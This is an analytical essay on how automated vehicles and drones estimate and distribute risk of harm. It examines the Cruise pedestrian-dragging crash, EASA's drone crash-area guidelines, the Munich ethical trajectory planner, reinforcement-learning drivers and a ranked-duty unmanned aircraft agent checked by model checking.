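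Both investigations depended on Cruise. Exponent used data that the company supplied, and Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Koopman (2024) later examined the crash but drew mainly on the same two reports, so his paper is not an independent check on the facts. The findings about the software are still fairly credible, because they reflect badly on the company that paid for the investigations.

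### Checking injury models against real crashes

Researchers can test an injury model on crashes they did not use to build it. They group crashes to which the model gives similar harm values and count how many people were seriously hurt. If the model gives 200 pedestrians a harm value of 0.24 each, about 48 should have serious injuries. Chance alone could easily produce any number from 36 to 60, but 80 would mean the model underestimates harm.

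This test can miss errors in the crash records themselves. Suppose 1,000 pedestrian collisions at a certain speed cause 100 serious injuries. The police record 95 of those, but only 450 of the 900 milder cases. Serious injuries then make up 95 of the 545 recorded collisions, or 17 per cent, when the true figure is 10 per cent. A model built on these records will overestimate harm, and it will still pass a test on other records from the same police force. If people report minor damage to cars more often than minor falls by cyclists, the error will also differ between road users and distort any comparison between them.

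Waymo has published models that estimate the chance of injury from the speed and direction of an impact. Researchers also built these from crashes involving human drivers, so the same gaps in the records affect them. Waymo's own crashes are too few to show whether the models are accurate. If a model gave an average 2 per cent chance of serious injury for the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, it would predict 1.3 serious injuries. Even if the model were exactly right, there would be a 27 per cent chance of seeing none.

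Company reports can also describe a crash incompletely. Cruise left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian from its one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA, and included it only in its 30-day report. Anyone testing a model on the earlier reports would have recorded that the car hit her and then stopped, and would have attributed all her injuries to the impact.

### Judging a crash afterwards and judging it on board

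Even a model that passes these tests may fail in a moving car, where less information is available. Researchers who apply the model after a crash know which vehicles collided and can reconstruct their speeds. Exponent's engineers went through the Cruise data frame by frame over several days, using views from several cameras. Simulations provide even better information, because the programmer sets every mass, position and speed.

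The car's software has to estimate all of these from sensor data in a fraction of a second. The Cruise car misjudged which side of it had hit the pedestrian, even though the collision had already happened and did not have to be predicted. To find out whether on-board estimates are reliable, a developer therefore has to test the whole process, from raw sensor data to harm value. The developer can do this by replaying real crashes and near misses through the car's own software, with its usual time limits, and comparing the results with a careful reconstruction. Checking an injury curve against hospital records tests only the last step.

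### Who is actually under the drone?

A census counts people where they live, which may be a poor guide to where they are during the day. Suppose a business district has 500 residents per square kilometre and a nearby suburb has 5,000. The business district looks ten times safer on census figures, so a drone relying on them would favour crashing there. But at midday the district may hold 20,000 people per square kilometre and the suburb 2,000. The district would then be ten times more dangerous, and the census ratio would be wrong by a factor of 100.

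Mobile phone data would correct much of this error, but a drone mostly endangers people who are outdoors. If 5 per cent of the office workers are outside at eleven and 30 per cent at lunchtime, the number of people exposed rises sixfold while the district's total stays the same. An average for the whole day would not show this change.

The other main input is the critical area. Aviation authorities, companies and individuals commented on EASA's draft guidelines for calculating this area, and EASA published the comments with its replies. One company, Ciconia, wanted a score for the importance of what lies below, so that a kindergarten would count for more than an industrial site. EASA replied that its guidelines cover only the size of the area. It added that no-fly zones protect critical sites and that operators account for crowded buildings in another part of the risk assessment.

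Several of the critics wanted evidence from real crashes. The French aviation authority asked for tests of how fast a small multirotor falls and how far it slides. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommended testing the different ways a drone can fail. It argued that a complete loss of power is probably not the worst case, because a drone is more likely to lose only some of its rotors and would then hit the ground with more energy as it tried to stay level. The FAA also warned that multirotors fall erratically and can throw out shrapnel on impact.

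EASA replied that it had calibrated its model for steep falls using a crash simulation by the defence company QinetiQ. Tests would still leave some uncertainty, because they would need many assumptions about failures, speeds, heights and ground conditions, but that is not a good reason to do without them. EASA also told another critic that simulations of a DJI Inspire, a small quadcopter, had validated the model. If these are the same simulations it used for calibration, the agreement is only weak evidence that the model is accurate, because EASA had already adjusted the model to fit them.

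The drone company Aerodron found a jump in the other model, which EASA took from JARUS. It entered three drones that each weighed 1.5 kilograms and flew at 15.5 metres per second:

| Wingspan | Critical area in the draft |
|---|---|
| 99 cm | 5.08 m² |
| 100 cm | 5.12 m² |
| 101 cm | 10.47 m² |

One extra centimetre doubled the area, which could put the drone in a higher risk class. The JARUS model also gave 10.47 square metres for a 101-centimetre drone that weighed only 100 grams and flew at 1 metre per second. EASA acknowledged the model's discontinuities as a limitation but kept its formulas. The agency later adopted a newer version, which still ignores sliding for drones under 1 metre and counts it for larger ones.

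Other commenters found plain mistakes. The draft added a speed to a force, and it divided by the length of each time step instead of multiplying by it. The division error makes no difference when steps last one second, but with steps of a hundredth of a second it makes the effect of air resistance 10,000 times too large. EASA corrected the formulas.

The Drone Industry Association Switzerland complained that the draft was too strict because EASA assumed every drone falls at its terminal velocity, the highest speed it can reach in a fall, when many fly too low to reach it. EASA kept the assumption as a worst case, which makes sense for deciding whether to permit a flight. But a worst-case figure can be misleading for choosing between two crash sites if it exaggerates the danger at one more than at the other.

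### What to do when the estimates are poor

A planner can widen the margins of error on its predictions in case they are less accurate than they seem. In the earlier overtaking example, a gap of 1.2 metres gave a collision probability of about 0.8 per cent. Doubling the standard deviation of the cyclist's position raises this estimate to about 12 per cent. The car would then need a gap of 2.4 metres to bring the estimate back to 0.8 per cent, so on many streets it would have to wait behind the cyclist or move into the oncoming lane.

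Deliberate overestimates can also change which option the planner chooses. Suppose a method that deliberately overestimates collision probabilities, like that of Tolksdorf and colleagues, raises the probability for X from 0.10 to 0.11 and for Y from 0.04 to 0.06. The risks become 0.033 and 0.036, so the planner chooses X even though Y is safer. Overestimates are useful for deciding whether a manoeuvre is safe enough, but less useful for ranking two dangerous ones.

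**Coarser harm categories.** A planner could sort collisions into a few classes, such as no injury, slight injury and serious injury. Harms of 0.30 and 0.60 might both count as serious, and small errors in them would no longer affect the choice. But the planner would then compare X and Y only by the probability of a collision, ignoring that a collision under Y is twice as likely to injure someone seriously. Errors near a boundary would also matter more, as with Aerodron's extra centimetre. Cruise's software used coarse categories too, and it chose the wrong response because it confused "front" with "side".

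The vehicle can have a fixed default action for whenever it is unsure, such as braking in its lane, or staying still after any collision that might involve a person. This approach requires the least information, and staying still would have prevented the car from dragging the woman in San Francisco. But a stationary car can obstruct traffic and keep someone trapped until rescuers lift it. Unnecessary braking can also be dangerous. In August 2024, Cruise recalled its software again because the car might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind.

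A default works best where following it usually does little harm and ignoring it could do serious harm. Staying still after an unexplained impact on a city street meets both conditions. For a drone losing power, the nearest equivalent is to head for the closest site its operator checked before take-off, unless its camera shows that people have gathered there.

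## By what rule should risk be divided among people on the road?

Even if a car's software estimated every risk correctly, it would still need a rule for choosing between a trajectory that puts most of the danger on one person and one that spreads it among several. The Munich planner combines five such rules, which Geisslinger and colleagues call ethical principles: keep the average risk low, keep people's risks equal, keep the worst possible injury mild, give less weight to people who caused the danger, and stay below a maximum acceptable risk.

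These rules can lead to different choices. Suppose an automated car can follow trajectory A, B or C, and each endangers a cyclist, the car's passenger and an oncoming driver. The numbers are invented.

| Trajectory | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Oncoming driver's risk | Worst harm to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.3 |

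Dividing a person's risk by the harm a collision would cause them gives the probability of that collision. Under A, a person who would suffer harm of 0.8 has a 2.5 per cent chance of being in a collision. Under C, no collision would cause harm above 0.3, but the cyclist has at least an 11 per cent chance of being in a collision.

### Average risk, equal risk and worst harm

The lowest-average rule comes from utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one with the best total result for everybody. Geisslinger and colleagues call it the Bayes principle. It adds up the risks and divides by n, the number of road users:

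J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

Lower values of J_B are better. J_B is 0.0200 for A, 0.0183 for B and 0.0267 for C, so the rule picks B, although the cyclist bears more than four-fifths of B's total risk. Geisslinger's dissertation gives a more extreme example. One option gives one person a 50 per cent chance of harm 1 and leaves a second person safe, while the other gives both of them a 50 per cent chance of harm 0.6. The average risks per person are 0.25 and 0.30, so the rule picks the first option, which puts all the danger on one person.

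The equality principle looks at the differences between people's risks:

J_E = (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

For B, the three differences are 0.040, 0.040 and 0, which average 0.0267. The average is 0.0133 for C and 0 for A, so A is the best option under the equality rule. The rule tends to protect vulnerable road users, because a collision harms them more. If a collision would cause harm of 0.6 to a cyclist and 0.2 to a driver, their risks are equal only when the cyclist is a third as likely as the driver to be in a collision. But using equality alone can lead to absurd choices. In another of Geisslinger's examples, certain harm of 1 for two people ranks above a 10 per cent chance of harm 0.1 for one of them, because the two people face equal risk in the first option.

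The third rule, called maximin, minimises the worst harm that anyone might suffer:

J_M = (highest H)^γ

C is the choice under this rule, which Geisslinger and colleagues trace to the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that social inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. Because the rule ignores probability, a vehicle following it would choose a near-certain milder injury over a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal one.

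### How the weights decide

The planner adds the three costs together, multiplying each by a weight:

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M

Geisslinger and colleagues argue that no single principle is enough, and cite a European Commission expert group that recommended using several. But when the principles are added together, whoever sets their weights decides how to resolve the disagreements between them.

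With equal weights of 1 and γ = 1, the costs are 0.820 for A, 0.945 for B and 0.340 for C. The car chooses C because harms are much larger numbers than risks, so the worst-harm term dominates. Geisslinger therefore uses γ as a discount factor to bring that term into a similar range to the others. At γ = 10, the car still chooses C, which costs 0.040 compared with 0.127 for A. At γ = 20, A's cost falls to about 0.032 while C's stays at 0.040, so the car chooses A. In this example, γ determines whether the car chooses A's small chance of a grave injury or C's larger chance of a milder one.

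B has the lowest average risk, but even with the worst-harm term left out, it ranks first only if the average has more than 16 times the weight of equality.

Equal weights can also make the planner endanger someone without helping anybody. Suppose trajectory D is the same as A except that the oncoming driver is in no danger, so the risks are 0.020, 0.020 and 0. D is better for the driver and no worse for anyone else. Its average is 0.0133, but its inequality is also 0.0133, for a total of 0.0267. A's total is 0.020, and the worst harm is the same for both, so the planner would choose A.

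Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Under the Munich formulas, raising the lowest risk in a scene improves a trajectory's overall score whenever equality has more than half the weight of average risk. Geisslinger and colleagues met this condition in their simulations by giving all the principles equal weight. A real car will seldom find two trajectories that differ only in the lowest risk, but the formulas would allow it to choose the one where that risk is higher.

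A planner could avoid the problem by giving extra weight to high risks instead of penalising differences between people's risks. For example, squaring each person's risk before adding gives 0.0012 for A, 0.0021 for B, 0.0024 for C and 0.0008 for D. This ranks A above B, as the equality principle does, but it also ranks D above A, and it never rewards making somebody less safe. I think this better expresses the concern behind the equality principle, that nobody should bear an exceptional share of the risk.

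Dividing by the number of road users also has the side effect that one person's danger counts for less when the car detects more people. Suppose one pedestrian has a risk of 0.01 and the only other road user has none. The average is 0.005. If the car detects 18 more people who are in no danger, the average falls to 0.0005, and the equality cost also falls to a tenth. The pedestrian is in as much danger as before, but that danger now counts for much less against the costs of delay and discomfort, which the planner adds to the risk cost in normal driving. Geisslinger and colleagues divide by the number of people so that the weights mean the same in every scene, but this only keeps the range of each cost the same, while the weight of one person's safety still varies.

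They do not set the weights, and suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might want different weights. Geisslinger later built an online survey to derive weights from people's answers. Letting each owner choose would be hard to defend, because the weights also determine the risk to people outside the car.

### People who caused the danger

The responsibility principle gives less weight to a person's risk if that person created it. To decide who is responsible, the planner calculates each road user's reachable set, the area that the person could physically and legally reach by a given moment. A cyclist, for example, is responsible for a predicted collision outside their reachable set, because they would have to break a traffic rule to get there, but not for one inside it.

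Every motor vehicle also carries a small amount of responsibility based on its mass, because pedestrians and cyclists bring much less danger to the road. A driver who runs into the back of another vehicle is usually responsible too, since that driver had more ways to avoid the crash.

The planner expresses responsibility as a number r, from 0 up to but not including 1, and calculates:

J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ

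It then subtracts this from the risk cost. In the three-person example, if the planner gives the average ten times the weight of equality and leaves out the worst-harm term, it chooses A. If the cyclist has run a red light and r is 0.5, the planner leaves half of the cyclist's risk out of the average and chooses B. This switch more than doubles the cyclist's risk, from 0.020 to 0.045.

Geisslinger and colleagues defend the principle partly as a deterrent, because pedestrians may learn to step in front of automated cars that always stop. Geisslinger concedes that people could see it as punishment, and suggests treating it as a duty to avoid collisions, like giving way. Deterrence is a weak reason here because a discount in a cost function will not influence people who have never heard of it. The discount would also apply to a three-year-old who runs into the road, since the child is outside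 the reachable set. The preprint acknowledges that a careless pedestrian differs from someone running for their life, though the car cannot tell them apart. It gives no values of r for particular violations.

The formula printed in the 2022 preprint also contains a mistake. The average divides each person's risk by n, the number of road users, but the responsibility term does not, and the planner multiplies both by the same weight. With three road users, a culpable pedestrian's risk R adds R/3 to the cost, while a responsibility of 0.5 subtracts R/2. If the pedestrian's risk rises from 0.010 to 0.020, the two terms together fall by about 0.0017, so they favor maneuvers that put the pedestrian in more danger.

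This happens whenever r is greater than 1/n, so with 20 road users a responsibility just over 0.05 is enough. The equality and worst-harm terms may counteract the reward, so the car would not necessarily act on it. The preprint claims that using the same weight prevents the planner from trying to raise a responsible person's risk without any benefit, but the printed formula does not guarantee that.

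Geisslinger's dissertation corrects this by dividing the responsibility term by n as well. He warns that subtracting responsibility costs "bears substantial danger", since the car might deliberately endanger the responsible person. With the correction, a person's share of the average becomes (1 − r) × R/n, which is always positive because r is below 1. In the example, raising the pedestrian's risk now adds 0.0017 to the cost instead of reducing it. Without the division, the discount for responsibility could give a car an incentive to hurt somebody, which is a good reason for outsiders to inspect the code that the car actually runs.

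### A limit on acceptable risk

The fifth principle works differently from the others, because the planner applies it before adding up any costs. It sorts the candidate trajectories into four levels:

1. valid trajectories
2. trajectories that exceed the maximum acceptable risk
3. trajectories that would collide with something on its predicted path
4. trajectories that the car cannot physically follow

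The planner picks from the highest level that contains a trajectory. If overtaking a cyclist exceeds the limit and staying behind does not, the car stays behind, however long the delay. If no trajectory is valid, the planner ignores comfort and progress and minimises the risk cost.

A limit of 0.04 on any one person's risk would rule out B, because the cyclist's risk is 0.045. A limit of 0.03 would leave only A. A limit of 0.01 would rule out all three, and the choice would depend on the weights after all. A limit therefore protects individuals in ordinary driving, when a safer choice usually exists, but gives little guidance in a dilemma.

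Geisslinger and colleagues point out that society already sets such limits without stating them. Speed limits, for example, allow some danger so that traffic can move faster. The researchers do not propose a value for their own limit, but they suggest today's level of safety with human drivers as a first indication. They add that the public will expect automated cars to be considerably safer.

A limit on the risk of each manoeuvre may sound strict but still allow many injuries. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 100,000 risk of serious injury, and a robotaxi makes 50 overtaking manoeuvres a day at exactly that limit. It would cause an average of 0.18 serious injuries a year, or about one every five and a half years. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would seriously injure someone about every other day. A regulator would therefore need a limit on total risk per kilometre or per year as well as one for each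 manoeuvre.

### The 2,000-scenario simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested whether their planner shares risk more fairly by running it through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, an open collection of traffic situations for testing planners. The scenarios cover city streets, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and researchers designed others to be dangerous.

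The team compared three planners. The ethical planner weighted the average, equality and worst-harm principles equally, the selfish planner minimised only the automated car's risk, and the standard planner ignored risk. Because most risks were close to zero under all three, the team focused on the 100 highest values for each group of road users.

Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everybody compared with the standard planner. The car had about the same risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, while other road users, especially vulnerable ones, had clearly lower risks under the ethical planner. Geisslinger and colleagues describe this as a shift of risk from vulnerable road users to the car, in which vulnerable road users gain more than the car loses. Vulnerable road users still had the highest risks.

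The result was less clear in the simulated crashes, where harm to other road users as a whole was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The team attributes the difference between the estimated risks and the crash results to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The ethical planner's lower risks are also partly built in, because it minimised the same estimates that the team used to judge it. Harm in the simulated crashes is a more independent test, and it showed a smaller advantage over the selfish planner.

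The team left out the responsibility principle because the other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. The simulation therefore did not test the part of the formula with the mistake. The preprint's comparison also does not separate the effects of the three principles the team did use. It supports counting other people's risk, but it gives no reason to prefer the mixture of average, equality and worst harm to the average alone.

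### Do the principles belong together?

Geisslinger and colleagues published the planner in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023. The same year, the journal published a comment by Kirchmair and Paulo, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which questioned how the planner uses established ethical principles. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they argued that some of the principles were taken out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

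The three-person example shows that the second point is right. Geisslinger offers what amounts to an answer in his October 2023 dissertation. He describes three cases in which the principles conflict and treats this as a reason to combine them, because each one alone gives an unacceptable result in some cases. That is a reasonable defence of using several principles, but it doesn't justify any particular weights. A weighted sum can also select a trajectory that no single principle would, which makes the choice harder to explain to the person who was hurt.

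The criticism about context applies most strongly to the worst-harm principle. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society and the prospects they offer people over a whole life. In the planner, the worst-off person is whoever might suffer the gravest injury in the next two seconds. Someone could still defend the rule for traffic, but they would need reasons specific to traffic and could not rely on Rawls's authority alone.

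In *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, De Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020) derive a different rule from Rawls. They start from the action that distributes expected harm most evenly, then look for one that lowers the largest expected harm without raising anyone else's above the starting level. If we treat the risks in the three-person example as expected harms, this rule starts from A and stays there, because both B and C would increase the cyclist's risk. The Munich rule, also based on Rawls, picks C.

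### Three policies for a dilemma situation

De Moura and colleagues give the car one policy at a time rather than a blend of principles, and the car uses it only when every available action would lead to a collision. Otherwise, an ordinary planner drives the car by weighing progress, traffic rules and distance from others.

The contractarian policy is based on Rawls. The utilitarian policy picks the action with the lowest total expected harm. The egalitarian policy also adds up expected harms, but weights each one by how unevenly the harm is distributed.

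They tried all three policies in one simulated emergency. Two pedestrians suddenly stepped into the road, and the car moved into the opposite lane to avoid them. The simulation then abruptly moved an oncoming vehicle into the car's path. The car hit a pedestrian under every policy, but at different speeds.

| Policy | What the car did | Speed when it hit the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Contractarian | Kept its speed and steered away from the other vehicle | 4.0 m/s |
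| Utilitarian | Slowed down, then sped up slightly to escape the other vehicle | 3.1 m/s |
| Egalitarian | Sped up | 4.5 m/s |

The egalitarian policy did worst, and its chosen action was expected to hit both pedestrians. De Moura and colleagues suggest a different formula might work better and do not endorse any of the policies.

The results are more informative about the measure of harm than about the ethics. De Moura and colleagues calculate harm as a person's change in velocity multiplied by a constant for physical vulnerability. At these low speeds, the curves they used for the chance of death did not distinguish pedestrians from people in vehicles, so they set the constant to 1 for everybody. A pedestrian knocked over at 4 metres per second therefore counts as less harmed than a driver whose car changes speed by 7 metres per second.

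The contractarian policy selected an action with expected velocity changes of 4.4 and 4.0 metres per second for the two pedestrians. Under the illustrative injury curves used earlier, this gives about 0.12 expected serious injuries. The car could instead have braked and hit the other vehicle, with expected velocity changes of about 6.9 metres per second for that vehicle and 3.6 for the car. This gives about 0.02 expected serious injuries, counting one person in each vehicle. If the harm measure had accounted for how easily pedestrians are hurt, a policy of minimising total harm would have made the car hit the other vehicle. De Moura and colleagues recommend using the chance of serious injury in future work.

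The software was also far too slow for a car. In one test, looking one step further ahead raised the calculation time from 60 to 802 seconds. The policies apply only in a dilemma situation, so they don't cover how much room to leave a cyclist on an ordinary street.

### Putting road users in order

A planner can also avoid weights by ranking road users. Li and Okhrin describe a framework that minimises the risk to the highest-priority road user first, then to the next, and so on. This is called a lexicographic ranking because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

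In the three-person example, ranking the cyclist first selects A, and ranking either of the others first selects B. A strict ranking is easy to explain and does not depend on a hidden exponent, but it lets a trivial gain for one person outweigh any loss to everyone ranked lower. If a fourth trajectory reduced the cyclist's risk from 0.0200 to 0.0199 but raised the other two risks to 0.5, a strict ranking with the cyclist first would choose it.

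An engineer could soften this by treating risks within a certain margin as equal. The size of the margin would then act as a weight, since it would set how much extra risk the passenger should bear for a given benefit to the cyclist. Someone also has to justify the order. Physical vulnerability is a plausible basis, but it puts a cyclist who caused the danger ahead of a driver who did not.

### Learning from an ethical cost

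Li and Okhrin use the Munich formulas for average risk, equality and worst harm, but not responsibility, to train a driving program called EthicAR. They use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. EthicAR learns to drive well while keeping its accumulated ethical cost below a set limit. Dangerous moments are rare in normal traffic, so the training replays them more often.

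EthicAR trained for 1.5 million steps of a tenth of a second, or about 42 hours of driving, on 1,300 scenarios that Waymo had recorded in American cities. Li and Okhrin then tested it on 75 new scenarios. They compared three programs: one with the ethical cost, one with a selfish cost that counted only the car's own risk, and a standard one with no risk cost. The table gives the average risks.

| Version | Cost limit | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
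|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

At the strictest limit, the ethical version exposed others to 82 per cent less risk than the standard program. The selfish version also reduced the risk to others by 75 per cent, so most of the reduction came from considering risk at all. Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the car. That holds for the two stricter limits, but at a limit of 1.0 the selfish version faced less risk than the ethical one. The differences between the ethical and selfish versions are also small compared with the variation between scenarios.

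How the software learns can matter more than which principles it learns from. Li and Okhrin also trained a simpler program that had no memory of recent events. At the strictest limit, the ethical version of this program exposed others to more risk (0.213) than the selfish version did (0.158).

In one test scenario, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard program tries to overtake through a narrow gap, while EthicAR stays behind. A maximum acceptable risk would require the same behaviour, but EthicAR learns it during training, when it calculates the ethical cost. On the road, it acts on what it has learned without working out each person's risk. An investigator can retrieve the cost of every trajectory the Munich planner rejected, but EthicAR has no list of rejected trajectories and their costs.

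The rewards, which are separate from the ethical cost, also contain some value judgements. The program gains 25 points for reaching its destination and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It also loses 15 for leaving the road, so the reward alone penalises driving off an empty road as much as hitting a pedestrian. Li and Okhrin write that they treat all road users equally, which is true of the ethical cost but not of these penalties.

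The tests assume that the car perceives everything around it correctly. For pedestrians and cyclists, the risk calculation starts from their actual paths and adds random error, so it uses information that no car would have. The program's shortcut for collision probability, described earlier, may also understate the danger of a narrow overtake.

### Risk from each road user's point of view

A driver may not know what an automated car is about to do, especially if the car is in the driver's blind spot. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (February 2026) therefore estimates risk from both sides. The car's risk depends on how uncertain the car is about the other driver's movements, and the other driver's risk depends on how uncertain that driver is about the car's movements.

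The planner can minimise one of three costs. The egoistic cost counts only the risk to the car, the altruistic cost counts only the risk to others, and the collective cost is the average of the two:

J_collective = (J_egoistic + J_altruistic) / 2

The paper criticises the Munich planner for considering risk only from the automated car's perspective. This criticism is partly unfair, because the Munich harm model gives each party in a collision its own harm value. However, it does not estimate how well the other person can predict the car.

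Apart from that addition, the collective cost is close to the Munich planner's lowest-average rule. It adds up everyone's risk with equal weight and has no term for equality or worst harm. In the three-person example, it would choose B.

The researchers tested it on 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging and 65 came from recordings of an American motorway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two, assuming low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car's movements. Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent.

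At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left before an approaching vehicle arrived, while the collective car stopped to let it pass. Across the T-junction scenarios, the collective car still travelled about 52 metres on average, only about 1 per cent less than the egoistic one. When other drivers could predict the collective car well, it also drove more assertively and merged into a smaller gap.

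The altruistic cost gave the worst overall result. It put the car at much greater risk but did not consistently make others safer than the collective cost did. At least in these scenarios, engineers don't need to ignore the passenger's safety to protect other people.

The percentages depend on several assumptions:

- Other road users do not react to the car. A real driver would often brake if the car turned in front of them, so the egoistic car might be less dangerous than it seems. Drivers behind a waiting car might also do something risky.
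- The researchers set the three levels of uncertainty by hand, because models of how other people predict an automated car are still at an early stage. They gave everyone in a scenario the same level, although one driver may see the car clearly while another has it in a blind spot.
- Severity depends on the energy of the collision, which is a poor guide to pedestrians' injuries, as the earlier examples showed.
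- The car ignores collisions between other road users, including any that its own braking or swerving might cause.

The percentages also measure estimated risk, which the planner was designed to reduce, not injuries. They show that a car can shift a good deal of estimated risk away from others while adding only a little to its own. None of the three scenario sets focuses on pedestrians or cyclists, for whom the division of risk matters most.

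## Can a ranking of duties replace the calculation of risk?

Every rule in the previous section needs an estimate of risk or harm for each person, and those estimates are often poor. A machine could instead use a list of wrongs ranked by seriousness and choose the option whose worst wrong is the least serious. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe a prototype that does this for an unmanned aircraft. They wanted evidence that could help a regulator certify such aircraft. People expect a human pilot to break the rules of the air if that is the only way to save a life, and an unmanned aircraft needs to be able to do the same.

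### How the aircraft chooses a plan

A program called a rational agent makes the software's high-level decisions. It stores goals, plans for reaching them, and beliefs about the aircraft and its surroundings. Its ordinary plans all follow the rules of the air, and while one of them works, the agent does no ethical reasoning. If no plan applies, or one has failed, the agent requests new routes from a separate planning program. The planner labels each route with the wrongs it risks, and the agent compares the labels using its ethical policy, a list of wrongs ordered from least to most serious.

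Dennis and colleagues start from four general duties, in descending order of importance: to avoid harming people, harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. A programmer then turns these into specific wrongs for each phase of flight, because the danger of a movement depends on the phase. For example, an aircraft may hit someone if it moves ten metres to the left on the ground, but not if it does so in the air. Each wrong has a numerical rank, with higher numbers for graver wrongs.

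The agent first compares the most serious wrong that each plan risks. If two plans tie, it compares their next most serious wrongs, and so on. This ranking is lexicographic, like the ranking of road users that Li and Okhrin describe, but it orders wrongs instead of people.

In one test case, the aircraft is low on fuel and the agent cannot find a safe landing site. The planner offers three other sites.

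| Landing site | Wrongs risked, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Damaging critical infrastructure (4), hitting objects on the ground (3), breaking the 500-foot low-flying rule (2), damaging the aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | Hitting people (5), breaking the 500-foot rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Damaging critical infrastructure (4), breaking the 500-foot rule (2) |

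The gravest wrong is 4 for the power lines, 5 for the field with people and 4 for the road, so the agent rejects the field. To break the tie between the other two sites, it compares the next gravest wrong, which is 3 for the power lines and 2 for the road, and lands on the road. The low-flying rule does not affect the choice because landing at any of the sites breaks it.

In another case, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. Turning left risks damage to the aircraft (1) and the runway lights (2), turning right risks damage to the aircraft (1) and hitting a member of staff (3), and going straight on risks hitting a manned aircraft (4). The agent turns left.

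The agent can also try several plans in turn. In the third case, another aircraft approaches head-on and the agent turns right, as the rules require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner then generates three alternatives. A left turn breaks the turn-right rule (2). A return to base risks a collision with an aircraft (4). An emergency landing risks that collision too, as well as hitting objects on the ground (3) and breaking the 500-foot rule (2). The agent tries the left turn and, when the other aircraft matches the turn, returns to base.

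None of these choices required a probability or an injury curve. The planner only had to recognise which wrongs each route risked.

### What model checking proved

Model checking determines whether a stated property holds in every situation a system can reach, within a model of its surroundings. Testing a program covers only a selection of cases and may miss the one that goes wrong.

*Verifiable Machine Ethics*, a 2023 set of slides by Dennis, gives a small example. An agent has rules to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and to follow a path if it believes there is one. A model checker runs the agent with all four combinations of having or lacking each belief, and confirms that it tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. This does not show that the sensors will detect an obstacle or that the brakes will work.

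For the aircraft, Dennis and colleagues used a checker that runs the agent's own program code, so there is no separate description of the program that could differ from it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends this kind of agent and checker, and notes that the checking happens before operation and does not slow the agent down.

They checked the head-on case, allowing the other aircraft to appear or disappear at any point and each plan to succeed or fail. They proved four properties, one for each wrong. This is the property for hitting objects on the ground:

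□ (B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate(φ₃, φ₄))

The square means "always" and B means "the agent believes". φ₃ stands for hitting objects on the ground and φ₄ for hitting an aircraft. The formula means that whenever the agent selects a plan that risks hitting objects on the ground, every plan it has not yet tried risks hitting either objects on the ground or an aircraft. Together, the four properties show that the agent violates a concern only if every untried plan violates one at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states of the model and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer. Dennis and colleagues call the work preliminary and leave open whether it would scale to a larger system.

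These four properties do not prove that the agent always picks the best plan, because they do not cover how it breaks ties. If the agent made an emergency landing when it could still return to base, all four properties would hold because both plans risk hitting an aircraft, even though the landing adds two further wrongs. Dennis and colleagues note that similar properties could establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option. According to Dennis's slides, the group also checked the agent on unnamed plans with every combination of wrongs.

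### What the proof takes for granted

A proof about the agent's choices depends on the information the agent receives. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) claim only that the agent picks the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner labels a road as empty when a cyclist is on it, the agent may land on the cyclist without violating any proved property. In a 2015 workshop talk, Fisher explained that verifying the agent shows what the system tries to do and why, but not what it does.

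The ranking could also be wrong. The code listing for the brake-failure case numbers the wrongs in reverse, from 4 for damaging the aircraft to 1 for hitting a manned aircraft. This is probably a mistake, since the listing for the head-on case follows the definition in the text and the prototype did turn left. But an agent that applied the definition to the reversed numbers would fly straight towards the manned aircraft, because that plan risks only a wrong of rank 1. The agent would also pass the same kind of proof, since both other plans risk a wrong of rank 4.

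Small changes to the labels can change the result too. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) retell the low-fuel case with a shorter list of wrongs, in which the power lines and the road both count only as property damage. The two sites then tie, so the ranking no longer favours the road.

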